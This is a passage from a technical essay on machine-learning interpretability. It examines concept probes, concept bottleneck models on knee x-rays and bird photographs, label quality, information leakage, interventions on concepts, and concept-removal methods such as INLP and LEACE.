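A researcher can easily detect this effect by fitting the probe with a quarter of the labels, then half, then all of them, and plotting the accuracy on held-out data. If the curve is still rising at the end, more labels would help. A large difference between training and test accuracy, like the one Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found, is another warning sign.

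When more labels aren't available, a better penalty may help. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues noticed that the weights of their CAVs roughly followed a normal distribution when they used activations from before negative values were set to zero. With activations from after that step, the weights followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. Assuming in advance that the weights follow a Laplace distribution is equivalent to penalising their absolute values instead of their squares, so this penalty might suit the second case better. The researchers caution that the true distributions are generally unknown.

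### Concepts that occur together

If spurs and narrowing usually appear in the same knees, a probe for spurs can do well by detecting narrowing. Suppose both have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the layer encodes only narrowing. The best linear estimate of spurs is then 0.8 times the narrowing, with an error of √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. This error would be lower than the 0.68 on the real knees, even though the layer does not encode spurs. In a group of patients where the two findings were unrelated, the same probe would have an error of √(1 + 0.64) ≈ 1.28, which is worse than always guessing the average.

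The confusion therefore lowers a probe's accuracy mainly when the correlation changes, for example because the concept labels come from a different collection of images. Koh and colleagues appear to have fitted and tested their probes on the same collection, where correlated findings should have improved measured accuracy. Co-occurrence is thus unlikely to explain the gap, but it is a good reason to doubt that even an accurate probe has found the concept it is named after.

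When Nicolson and colleagues made red and triangles always appear together in their artificial images, the CAVs for the two concepts were nearly as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept. Concepts that exclude each other often had CAVs pointing in partly opposite directions, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green". *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that "beard" and "necktie" have similar directions for photographs of celebrities because both are common in pictures of men.

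*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* proposes adjusting the directions after fitting, using a penalty that pushes them towards right angles while preserving their ability to identify the concepts. In its experiments, this made it easier to add or remove one concept without affecting the others. However, it may be useful for a network to represent related concepts in similar directions, and directions at right angles would then describe the network inaccurately.

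*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends another remedy, which is to take all the probe's training images from one class. If the images with and without the concept are both typical of that class, the class's other features don't help to separate them, and the probe has to rely on the concept. For the knees, this would mean fitting a spur probe to x-rays that all have the same grade. This would be a demanding test, because variation within a grade is what a network is most likely to discard.

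### Telling the causes apart

Each of these tests changes one thing about the probe or the network. The last two columns show which of them Koh and colleagues reported.

| Test | What an informative result would mean | Knees | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe earlier layers | If they are more accurate, later layers lost the concept or changed its form | Yes | No |
| Fit a nonlinear probe to the same layer | If it gains on real labels but not on random ones, the concept is there in nonlinear form | No | No |
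| Add concept labels | If accuracy keeps rising, the probe had too few | No | No |
| Fit and test within one grade or species | If accuracy collapses, the ordinary probe probably relied on other concepts | No | Impossible with class-level labels |
| Fine-tune the features on concept labels | If accuracy rises, the input contains more than the probe could read | Yes, by training the bottlenecks | Yes, by training the bottlenecks |

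No single row is conclusive. On the knee data, the best probe read the final ResNet block, and probes on earlier blocks were less accurate. This doesn't show that the final block kept all the information about the bone spurs. By the data-processing inequality, the earlier blocks contained at least as much of it, but perhaps in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. Probes on the layers after the final block were also less accurate, which would be expected if the network was discarding detail before predicting the grade. But those layers are also much narrower, with 10 to 50 units, so a linear probe had fewer inputs.

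Koh and colleagues fine-tuned only the last 12 convolutional layers of the ResNet in their knee models, so the standard model and the bottlenecks should have the same early layers, with weights from ImageNet. The bottlenecks reached an error of 0.53 starting from those early activations. The standard model's early layers must therefore contain enough information to reach the same error, and any loss of information happened in later layers. In effect, the first half of a bottleneck is a very flexible nonlinear probe on the standard model's early layers.

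For the knees, the probe may have recovered less because the final block had lost the findings, because the block held them in nonlinear form, or because the probe had too few labels for its size. The comparison can't separate these explanations. For the birds, lost information is an unlikely cause because the labels were class-level. The remaining possible causes are the form of the activations in a narrow layer and the fitting of the probe. The better results from the wider layer suggest that the form of the activations was important.

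Koh and colleagues suggest that post-hoc methods can fail when a model does not learn the concepts. Their experiment is compatible with this, but fitting a nonlinear probe on the final block with increasing numbers of labels would have tested it more directly.

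## What a bottleneck's concept accuracy measures

On both the knees and the birds, a bottleneck's units matched the concept labels more closely than linear probes did. But concept accuracy measures only agreement with the labels, and many of the labels don't describe the image they belong to. A bird's labels describe its species, and many zeros in the knee data mean only that no radiologist looked. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the bottlenecks were better at detecting bone spurs or red wings.

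### Where the labels come from

The bird attributes came from online workers who were not bird experts, with one worker per photograph. Workers labeled similar attributes inconsistently, so one might call a belly red and another might call it rufous. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets it, even if the wings are outside the picture. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote, which left 112 of the original 312.

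The vote removes mistakes, but it also removes real variation, because males can look different from females and young birds from adults. If 60% of the photographs of a species show red males, the vote labels the brown females red too.

The knee labels belong to individual x-rays, but the rule mentioned earlier fills in some of them. Radiologists scored 18 findings besides the overall grade. Koh and colleagues discarded eight of them, such as cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. Of the ten they kept, eight describe spurs and sclerosis, and the rule sets these to zero for anyone who never reached grade 2 in either knee.

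A spur score above zero therefore implies that the patient reached grade 2 at some point, so eight of the ten concept labels partly encode the grade. The rule also creates differences between labels that no network could detect from the x-rays. If two people have the same faint spur today and one develops arthritis in the other knee three years later, that person's x-ray keeps the radiologist's score, while the other person's gets a zero.

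*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) measured how closely the ten labels are tied to the grade. A model that received the true labels predicted the grade with an RMSE of 0.16, compared with 0.42 to 0.44 for bottlenecks that estimated the labels from the x-ray. Much of the tie between labels and grade is appropriate, since radiologists base the grade on these findings. The zeros also contribute, but they should help a probe on a grading network at least as much as a bottleneck, so they don't explain the gap between probe and bottleneck. They probably make both look better at finding spurs than they are.

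### Looking the concepts up

The bird labels allow a more complete shortcut because all birds of a species share the same 112 labels. A model that can identify the species can therefore look up the attributes in a table. Such a table has an error of about 3% if one attribute in ten is present, by the previous section's estimate.

That share may be too low. Koh and colleagues describe the imbalance as about 1 to 9, but the accuracies they report imply more positive labels. If a model makes as many false "present" answers as false "absent" ones, its error rate e and its F1 score determine the share p of labels that are positive:

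p = e / (2(1 − F1)).

The probe's error of 0.093 and F1 of 0.77 give p = 0.20, and the bottleneck's error of 0.034 and F1 of 0.92 give p = 0.21. The formula is only approximate here because the F1 scores are averages over attributes, but two quite different models give nearly the same value.

If one label in five is positive, two unrelated species differ on up to 32% of the attributes, and the table's error rises to the 5.6% mentioned earlier, still well below the linear probe's 9.3%. So whichever share is right, the standard model could have reached a concept accuracy of at least 94% without anyone training it on concepts, and without its checking the wings or the beak in any particular photograph. (The higher share is kinder to the probe in one respect. Always answering "absent" would then be wrong 20% of the time, and the probe's error is less than half of that.)

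There is some evidence that bird bottlenecks do something like identifying the species and then looking up its attributes. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) scored a photograph as correct only if the model got all 112 attributes right. The paper's best model, which predicts each attribute using its earlier predictions, got every attribute right in 81.4% of photographs and the species right in 81.7%. A model that looked up attributes by species would produce similarly close figures, because it would get every attribute right whenever it got the species right. A model similar to the paper's best one, but predicting each attribute separately, scored 68.0% on attributes and 79.5% on species.

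Havasi and colleagues credit the improvement to modelling correlations between concepts, such as fur and scales excluding each other. Modelling these correlations is sensible, but with class-level labels at most 200 combinations of attributes occur, and learning which ones occur amounts to learning the species.

### Checking the labels against the photographs

Saralajew and colleagues audited the bird data by comparing the class-level labels with the workers' original answers for each photograph. The labels matched the answers for only about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. When they kept only the answers that workers had marked as definite, about 55% of the total, agreement rose to just 84%, so workers' uncertainty was not the main reason for the mismatch.

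Some of the disagreement comes from parts the photograph doesn't show, some from the vote, and some from workers' mistakes, such as describing a bird's tail when only its head is visible. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker marked an attribute that the species label leaves out. In the rest, the species label includes an attribute that the worker didn't mark. If one species label in five is positive, this second kind of conflict affects about a third of the positive labels.

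A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore score 82% on the class-level labels. The audit's joint bottleneck scored 94.8%. A better observer might score above 82%, because the workers made mistakes. But some of the attributes are out of view, and a model can only get those right by relying on what is typical of the species.

The bottleneck reached 80.2% accuracy with the workers' own answers as labels. By comparison, the table shows that someone who knew the species and ignored everything else about the photograph would get about 82%. The bottleneck's AUROC was only 64%, where random scores would give 50%. Bottlenecks trained on the class-level labels did slightly better on the workers' answers (81%) than those trained on the answers themselves.

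In the audit, Saralajew and colleagues also measured how well the attributes predict the species. They gave classifiers only the workers' answers for each photograph, and the best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly. A bottleneck trained on the same answers identified 58.2%. When they rounded its concept scores to yes or no and fitted a class probe to them, the probe still identified 52.1%. The bottleneck's answers were therefore much more informative about the species than the human answers it was trained to predict.

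Part of this may be legitimate, because a network that learns from thousands of photographs can average out the mistakes of individual workers. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as a reference point and don't claim that legitimate concept scores can't exceed it, but they wanted to know where the rest came from.

### Where in the photograph the evidence lies

One way to test this is to limit how much of the bird each concept score can depend on. Ordinary image networks combine information from most or all of the picture before they estimate a concept. Saralajew and colleagues replaced the part that does this with a network whose features each depend on one small square of a 224-pixel-wide image. Each concept's score is its highest score across the squares. They trained the models on class-level concept labels alone, froze them, and fitted class probes to the concept scores.

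| Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from concept scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

With squares of 33 pixels, concept accuracy fell by only 5 points, but species accuracy fell by 29. Most of the information about species in the concept scores therefore came from outside any single small patch. Some of the lost information was about the concepts themselves, since a small patch can't show the shape of a wing or a pattern that runs across the back. Changing the network may also have had other effects. The similarity between 42.8% and the 37.5% from the workers' answers may be partly luck, because the same local model trained on those answers supported only 25%.

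With a local model, researchers can also see exactly which patch produced a score. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that patch was near the part named in the concept. With class-level labels, it was for 80% of the head and beak attributes, but for only 18% of the body attributes, 21% of the wing attributes and 1% of the tail attributes. The model often predicted the colour of the belly from the head, which works because the head is a good guide to the species and, under class-level labels, the species determines the belly's colour. With the workers' answers as labels, the figures were 59% for the head, 46% for the body and 8% for the tail.

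They then blurred the named part and measured how far the concept score fell. In the local model it fell by 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, 0.36 more than when they blurred a random area. Blurring the head had a far larger effect than blurring other parts, which again suggests that the model uses the head as a substitute for the named part. In the same test on a concept embedding model, scores fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 0.02 more than for a random area, yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. Someone reading those scores would have seen almost no sign of why the prediction changed.

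The audit didn't include the patch or blurring tests on an ordinary bottleneck. Margeloiu and colleagues had earlier used saliency maps on ordinary bottlenecks and found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, while the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. They suspect saliency maps may not suit this purpose, so the maps are weak evidence on their own. Saralajew and colleagues cite a benchmark in which most concepts in standard bottlenecks failed a location test across eight network designs.

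Concept accuracy hardly reflects this kind of failure. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* describes a bottleneck trained with annotations of where each part is. On the birds, the point that contributed most to a concept score was close to the right part 98.4% of the time. Without the location training, this fell to 17.8%. But the measure of how well the scores ranked photographs with the concept above those without it stayed about the same, at 32.8% compared with 32.0%.

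#### Birds on new backgrounds

The results are more favourable to the bottleneck when the backgrounds change. When Koh and colleagues shuffled the backgrounds among the species for the test, the bottlenecks misidentified 48–50% of the birds, compared with 63% for the standard model.

If the bottlenecks had recognised the species mainly from the scenery and then inferred the attributes from the species, they would presumably have done as badly as the standard model. Koh and colleagues do not claim that the benefit is general, because it depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and test.

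The same test doesn't show that the bottlenecks used the right part of the bird. Their concept error rose from about 0.03 to 0.07, almost exactly in proportion to their species error, and was 14–16% of the species error in both conditions. This would be expected if the models identified the species first and then looked up its attributes. But wrong attributes would also lead to wrong species in a model that has no other information, and the averages don't show which came first.

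### How a concept score carries other information

So far the question has been what evidence a concept score rests on. A separate problem is that the score may pass on more than the concept, even when the concept itself is right. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage with mutual information. If C is the true concept label, Ĉ the value of the concept's unit and Y the task label, the unit leaks when

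I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

A unit can also leak information about another concept, when it reveals more about that concept than the true label C does.

Leakage is possible because a unit holds a number, while the concept is only a yes or a no. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a model that has to distinguish cats from dogs with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the concepts are useless for the task. But if the network gives cats a probability of 0.99 for fur and 0.97 for a tail, and gives dogs the reverse, the label predictor can tell them apart by comparing the two numbers.

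Joint training rewards this. With the usual loss, a probability of 0.97 gives a concept loss of −ln 0.97 ≈ 0.03 and one of 0.99 gives 0.01, so the trick raises the concept loss by 0.02 for each image. Telling cats from dogs with confidence lowers the task loss by almost ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Concept accuracy doesn't change, because both probabilities round to "present".

#### Leakage without joint training

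Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that the problem remains even if g learns the concepts before anyone introduces the task. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network on the two concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer was always no. They then froze that network and trained a second one to predict from the two concept scores whether the digit was odd or even.

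The true concept labels are the same for every image, so predictions from them can't beat guessing, which is right 50% of the time. The second network was right 69% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept's probability depends on how far the image is from the concept's decision boundary. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and the scores preserve some of that ordering, which happens to help distinguish odd digits from even ones. This works even with meaningless concepts. When Mahinpei and colleagues used 100 random divisions of the images as concepts, predictions from the scores were 92% accurate on a similar task.

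#### Leakage when a concept is missing

Leakage gets worse when the concept list omits something the task needs. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent quantities and asked whether at least two were positive. They trained a joint bottleneck with concept labels for only two of the three.

A model that uses only the two known signs can reach an accuracy of at most 75% and an AUROC of 0.875. Half the time the two signs agree and settle the answer. The other half of the time they differ, and the answer depends entirely on the missing sign, so the model has to guess. A network trained on the two true labels reached exactly those figures, but the bottleneck reached an AUROC of 0.999. Each of its two units also predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, whereas an independent quantity would give 0.5.

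Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the unit didn't reliably learn that concept. Even with labels for all three concepts, each unit predicted its own concept almost perfectly but also predicted the other two with an AUROC of around 0.65. Even near-perfect concept accuracy therefore doesn't rule out leakage.

Margeloiu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the knee data, training bottlenecks with only one concept. The true value of one finding predicts the grade with an RMSE between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding. Joint bottlenecks with one concept reached 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint bottleneck with all ten. The RMSEs of independent and sequential bottlenecks were much closer to those obtained from the true finding.

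This is strong evidence that a single unit can act as a disguised severity score, but the effect is probably weaker in the full model. Margeloiu and colleagues kept λ at 1, and the training objective sums the concept losses, so with one concept instead of ten, the concept labels have roughly a tenth of the influence they had in Koh and colleagues' model.

#### Detecting and reducing it

The most direct remedy is what Havasi and colleagues call a hard bottleneck, which passes only a yes or a no to the label predictor. This removes fine differences, such as that between 0.97 and 0.99. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a check on this that shuffles the concept labels. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance at the task. On two collections of small photographs, hard bottlenecks fell to chance or near it, but a bottleneck built without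 human concept labels remained almost as accurate as before.

However, hard concepts don't help much on the birds because, as Saralajew and colleagues point out, a species can often be identified from its 112 yes-or-no labels alone. In their joint bottleneck, trained on class-level labels, rounding the concept scores reduced the accuracy of a class probe only from 69.0% to 68.5%, so nearly all the information about the species was in the yes-or-no answers.

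Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead add a penalty during training for anything a unit retains beyond its own concept. They are right that predicting a concept doesn't stop a unit from encoding something else, but their title overstates the case a little, since the bottleneck is still the label predictor's only input.

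Another result from the audit shows that concept accuracy has little to do with what the label predictor uses. In an ordinary bird bottleneck, a concept score depends on both the length and the direction of the feature vector. When Saralajew and colleagues removed all the effects of length, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. The bottleneck was weak to begin with, and lost information may not explain the whole drop in species accuracy, because confining the scores to a narrow range may have made the label predictor harder to train.

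### Whether leakage is always a fault

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers have been too quick to treat leakage as a defect. Most real lists of concepts are incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can name in advance everything that matters. If the true values of the listed concepts don't determine the answer, a model that uses only them has to be inaccurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model just because it avoids leakage.

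On this view, whether leakage is harmful depends on how the model stores the extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the representation preserves what the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts, and if the information about each concept sits in a part of the representation that a person can overwrite without destroying the rest. To encourage this, training also includes the task loss computed with every concept estimate replaced by its true value.

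Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the birds with only 22 concepts. One model was an independent bottleneck, which has little room for leakage. The other was a hybrid with 500 additional units that had no concept labels. The results were:

| Model | Concept AUROC (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 93.9 | 47.6 |
| Hybrid with 500 extra units | 93.7 | 73.3 |

The hybrid also seemed to use the concepts in much the same way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent bottlenecks that started from different random weights. Without the additional loss, the average was only 2.0.

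The practical argument is convincing, because someone who needs to name birds and has 22 attributes should prefer the hybrid. The claim that the hybrid is no less interpretable is harder to accept. Five large weights can match while 500 smaller ones contribute much of the prediction, and something must account for the extra 26 points of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even the predictions of a model without leakage can't be fully explained. But such a model computes its answer from the 22 concepts, even when the answer is wrong, so a reader who sees those concepts can follow the computation.

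Saralajew and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that some leakage is useful on datasets with incomplete attributes, such as the birds, but want researchers to establish where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. Concept accuracy does not help establish this, since it differs by only 0.2 points between the two models in the table.

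## Changing a concept and watching the prediction

In a bottleneck model, the radiologist can find out directly how much a grade depends on bone spurs through an intervention, in which she changes the model's value for bone spurs and sees how the grade changes. High concept accuracy doesn't measure this dependence.

### Overwriting a unit in a bottleneck

Suppose she notices that the model mistook a flaw in the image for a spur, and she overwrites the spur unit with the value for "no spur". The resulting change in the grade shows how that one estimate affects the model's output, not how spurs affect knees. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help to predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong estimate of swelling can still improve the prediction.

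They tested interventions using the concept labels in place of a radiologist's corrections. For every x-ray in the test set, they replaced the model's concept estimates with the true labels one at a time, in an order chosen using validation data. Replacing two of the ten concepts cut the error in the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Among the training schemes, the independent bottleneck had the lowest error when all ten concepts were replaced, although it had been slightly worse than the others before any replacement. Its label predictor was the only one trained on true concept labels, which are what these interventions supply.

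Replacing a joint model's concept estimates with true values can even make its predictions worse. On the knee data, this slightly raised the error when Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01, so that the grade counted far more than the concepts. The units no longer matched their labels well, so f couldn't use the true value for "spur" correctly. Interventions also helped less when f was a single weighted sum than when it was a small network, even though both versions had similar accuracy beforehand. Koh and colleagues say they don't know why.

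Changing a concept in the sequential and joint bird models takes an extra step, because f receives raw concept scores (logits) rather than probabilities, while a person can only say whether the wing is red. The sigmoid reaches 1 only for an infinite logit, so Koh and colleagues needed a finite substitute. They set the logit to the 95th percentile of its values on the training photographs if the attribute is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. This rule is rather arbitrary. For an attribute that only ten of the 200 species have, the top 5% of logits are roughly all the "present" ones, so the 95th percentile is about the weakest of them.

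Koh and colleagues suspected that this rule made the interventions less effective, so they trained another joint model whose f received probabilities. Interventions worked better in this model, but its species error without intervention was 22.4%, up from 19.9%.

They also changed related attributes together, since a person who sees a red wing knows that it isn't black. They corrected an attribute only if the photograph showed that part of the bird. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes, partly because they chose the groups in random order.

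These results are better than we should expect in practice, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge for the birds. The "true" attributes are those of the species, so each correction gives the model some information about the species that may not be visible in the photograph. The zeros in the knee labels also give some information about the grade. No radiologist or birdwatcher took part, and either would sometimes enter the wrong value.

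### Editing a network that has no concept units

Koh and colleagues regard interventions as the main advantage of a bottleneck over a probe. They argue that even if a weighted sum of activations predicts bone spurs well, it is unclear how to modify the activations to change only the network's estimate of spurs.

Laguna and colleagues proposed a way to do it:

1. Fit a probe q to the activations **a** of one layer, using a modest set of inputs with concept labels.
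2. For a new input, choose the desired concept values **c**′ and look for activations **a**′ that are close to **a** but that the probe reads as **c**′.
3. Pass **a**′ through the remaining layers and record the new prediction.

In step 2 they minimise

λ · L_C(q(**a**′), **c**′) + d(**a**, **a**′),

where L_C is the concept loss and d is a distance, usually the ordinary Euclidean one. A large λ favours agreement with the desired concepts, and a small λ keeps the activations near their original values. They solve this by gradient descent, which also works for nonlinear probes.

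For one linear probe, and if the new score has to match exactly, no search is necessary. The probe's score is **w** · **a** + b, and the desired logit is t. The change in the activations, **δ**, must then satisfy

**w** · **δ** = t − **w** · **a** − b.

Any part of **δ** at right angles to **w** makes the change longer without affecting the score, so the shortest **δ** is a multiple of **w**. Solving for the multiple gives

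**a**′ = **a** + (t − **w** · **a** − b) **w** / ‖**w**‖².

The edit therefore moves the activations along the CAV until the score reaches the desired value. (TCAV measures the effect of an infinitely small step in the same direction.) As with the bird logits, the experimenter has to choose a finite t.

#### Side effects

Changing one concept this way usually changes others. Suppose the probes for spurs and narrowing have the weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). To raise the spur logit by 2, the formula adds (2, 0) to the activations. This also raises the narrowing logit by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, although the edit was meant to change only spurs. In a bottleneck this can't happen, because overwriting one unit leaves the others unchanged.

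One remedy is to require that the edit leave the narrowing logit unchanged. The shortest such edit is (2, −1.5), since 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and its length is 2.5 instead of 2. The more similar the two directions are, the longer the edit has to be. If the cosine of the angle between them were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the length would be about 6.4. Long edits may produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training.

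The method of Laguna and colleagues includes a soft version of this remedy. Their **c**′ lists every concept, with the probe's estimates for the ones the person leaves alone, so the search avoids changing those, but it can still change anything that has no probe.

#### Measuring the response

Laguna and colleagues call a model intervenable if correct concept values improve its predictions. They define intervenability as

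E[ L_Y(prediction before the edit, y) − L_Y(prediction after the edit, y) ],

where L_Y is the task loss, y is the true label, and the average runs over inputs and over the choice of concepts to change. If the average loss falls from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, intervenability is 0.4. The same definition applies to a bottleneck, with an overwritten unit in place of edited activations.

They point out that a value near zero is ambiguous. The network may not use the concepts, or it may already represent them so well that the true values add nothing.

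They also fine-tune the network with intervenability as the training objective. Fine-tuning changes only the layers after the edit, training them to predict the label well from activations in which a random half of the concepts have been set to their true values. The earlier layers and the probe stay fixed, so the probe's concept accuracy doesn't change.

### How networks responded to the edits

Laguna and colleagues compared standard networks, joint bottlenecks and fine-tuned networks. Their artificial data had 30 yes-or-no concepts. In one version these concepts completely determined the label, and in another the label also depended on 90 hidden concepts. The table gives the task AUROC before any intervention, and the last column shows the effect of supplying true concept values.

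| Data | Standard | Bottleneck | Fine-tuned | Effect of interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, complete concepts | 0.686 | 0.713 | 0.695 | Much larger for the bottleneck than for the standard network; fine-tuning closed most of the gap |
| Animal photographs | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.996 | All improved; the fine-tuned network overtook the bottleneck |
| Chest x-rays | 0.789 | 0.765 | 0.808 | None for the standard network; the fine-tuned network overtook the bottleneck |

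The differences in the first row are smaller than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.04 or more. With the 90 hidden concepts, the standard network did better than the bottleneck because it could use information that the 30 listed concepts leave out. Fine-tuning kept that advantage and made interventions more effective.

So Koh and colleagues were too pessimistic about editing standard networks in general. Fine-tuning also needed few labels. On the artificial data, interventions still had a clear effect when Laguna and colleagues used 0.5% of their validation set, or about 50 examples.

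On the chest x-rays, the probe had matched the bottleneck's AUROC for the findings, yet correcting the findings did not improve the standard network's predictions. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may not rely strongly on these findings. An incomplete concept list is a less likely explanation, because the task was to predict whether the x-ray showed any finding, and the true findings should nearly determine the answer. For the same reason, the fine-tuned network's success is less impressive than it looks. The network may have learned only to predict "finding" whenever a listed finding is present, and a doctor who can supply the findings has little need for that prediction.

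Testing a fine-tuned network also doesn't answer the radiologist's question, which was whether the network that graded the knee used the spur. The fine-tuned network may be a better tool for her to work with, but its later layers have learned to respond to the spur probe since the knee was graded.

The results for standard networks depend on how the edit is made. With cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance, interventions helped less on the artificial data and slightly reduced the AUROC on the animal data. A nonlinear probe made interventions more effective on both datasets, as did larger values of λ. However, when Laguna and colleagues plotted activations from the artificial data before and after editing, the edited activations mostly stayed among the originals at λ = 0.2, but many lay outside them at λ = 0.4. The main experiments used λ = 0.8, so some of the reported effects probably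 come from activations that no real input would produce. Laguna and colleagues also warn that if the probe is inaccurate, the edits are likely to be spurious and may do harm.

### Removing a concept

A related test removes the concept altogether. Ravichander and colleagues had used such a test only to show that a network doesn't need a concept. With a method called amnesic probing, researchers also conclude that the network was using the concept if it does worse after the removal.

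The formula for the smallest edit already contains a simple kind of removal. Setting t equal to b for every input gives

**a**′ = **a** − (**w** · **a**) **w** / ‖**w**‖²,

which is a projection onto the directions that the probe ignores, called its null space. The probe then gives every image the same score. A second probe may still find the concept in a different direction, however. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeats the two steps, as Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) explain in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*: fit a probe, project, fit another, and continue until no linear probe can predict the concept.

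The example with two units from earlier sections shows why one projection may not be enough. Logistic regression approached the direction (1, −1) there. Removing it leaves the images with the concept higher on average than the others:

| Original | Concept | After removing (1, −1) | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | present | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| (3, 2) | present | (2.5, 2.5) | (2, 2) |
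| (0, 1) | absent | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 2) | absent | (1.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) |

A second round of INLP would remove the remaining direction, and with it everything else that the two units contained.

The last column shows the result of LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). It needs only one step. LEACE makes the average activations the same for inputs with and without the concept. Once the averages are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, at least on the data used for fitting. Of all the linear maps (with an added constant) that equalise the averages, LEACE moves the activations the least in mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, and if the covariance matrix Σ has an inverse, the formula comes to

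**a**′ = **a** − [ **d**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**a** − **μ**) / **d**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ **d** ] **d**,

where **d** is the difference between the two groups' averages and **μ** is the overall average. In the example **d** is (2, 0) and the factor in square brackets works out as half the difference between the two units. LEACE thus sets the first unit equal to the second, and the second survives untouched. The activations move along the difference of means, by an amount that depends on the classifier's direction, (1, −1).

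### When the probe removes the wrong thing

All this assumes that the probe's direction represents only the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it often doesn't, even under ideal conditions. They assumed that some units represent only the concept, others represent only what the task needs, and the concept units alone are enough to classify every example correctly. A probe could therefore classify the examples without the task units, but it still gives those units weight if they happen to separate the examples nearest the boundary, because this widens the gap between the two groups.

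Suppose one unit represents spurs and another narrowing. Knees with spurs have the activations (1, 1) or (3, −1), and knees without spurs have (−1, −1) or (−3, 1). The first unit alone classifies them all correctly, with a minimum distance of 1 between the points and the boundary. But the direction (1, 1) raises the minimum distance to √2 ≈ 1.41, so a probe that maximizes this distance gives narrowing as much weight as spurs. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution.

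If a network's grade depends only on the second unit, projecting out (1, 1) makes the grade depend on spurs too, because it changes that unit from n to (n − s)/2, where s is the activation of the spur unit. The knees at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which differed in narrowing, both move to (0, 0). Another round of INLP would erase the rest.

To see whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues started with text classifiers trained on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. A sound removal method should not reduce such a classifier's accuracy. In one dataset, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. INLP eventually reduced task accuracy to 50%, which is chance, and did so faster the more often the concept and the task label agreed. In another, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another,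 and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Accuracy again fell to chance, except when concept and label were uncorrelated. On two collections of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60%.

A researcher using amnesic probing would conclude from each of these drops that the classifier had used the concept. This is a serious problem for the method, which should show that these classifiers had not used it.

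Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy starts to fall isn't safe either. In the number-word task, when concept and label agreed in 80% of the examples, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at the point where accuracy began to fall, more than it had with the original classifier. Kumar and colleagues found similar failures in adversarial removal, which trains a network so that a probe can't recover the concept. This training made a clean classifier start to use the concept.

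They recommend running any removal method on a clean classifier first. They also propose a spuriousness score,

| 1 − (accuracy of the classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier) |,

with both accuracies measured on the examples where concept and label disagree with their usual pairing. If the classifier gets 60% of these right and a clean one gets 80%, the score is 0.25. For the knees, the examples would be those with large spurs but a low grade, or the reverse.

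### Concepts that are tied to the label

LEACE avoids INLP's repeated projections, but correlation between concepts affects it too. If knees with spurs also tend to have narrower joints, the difference between the averages for knees with and without spurs partly reflects narrowing, so erasing that difference also erases some of the information about narrowing.

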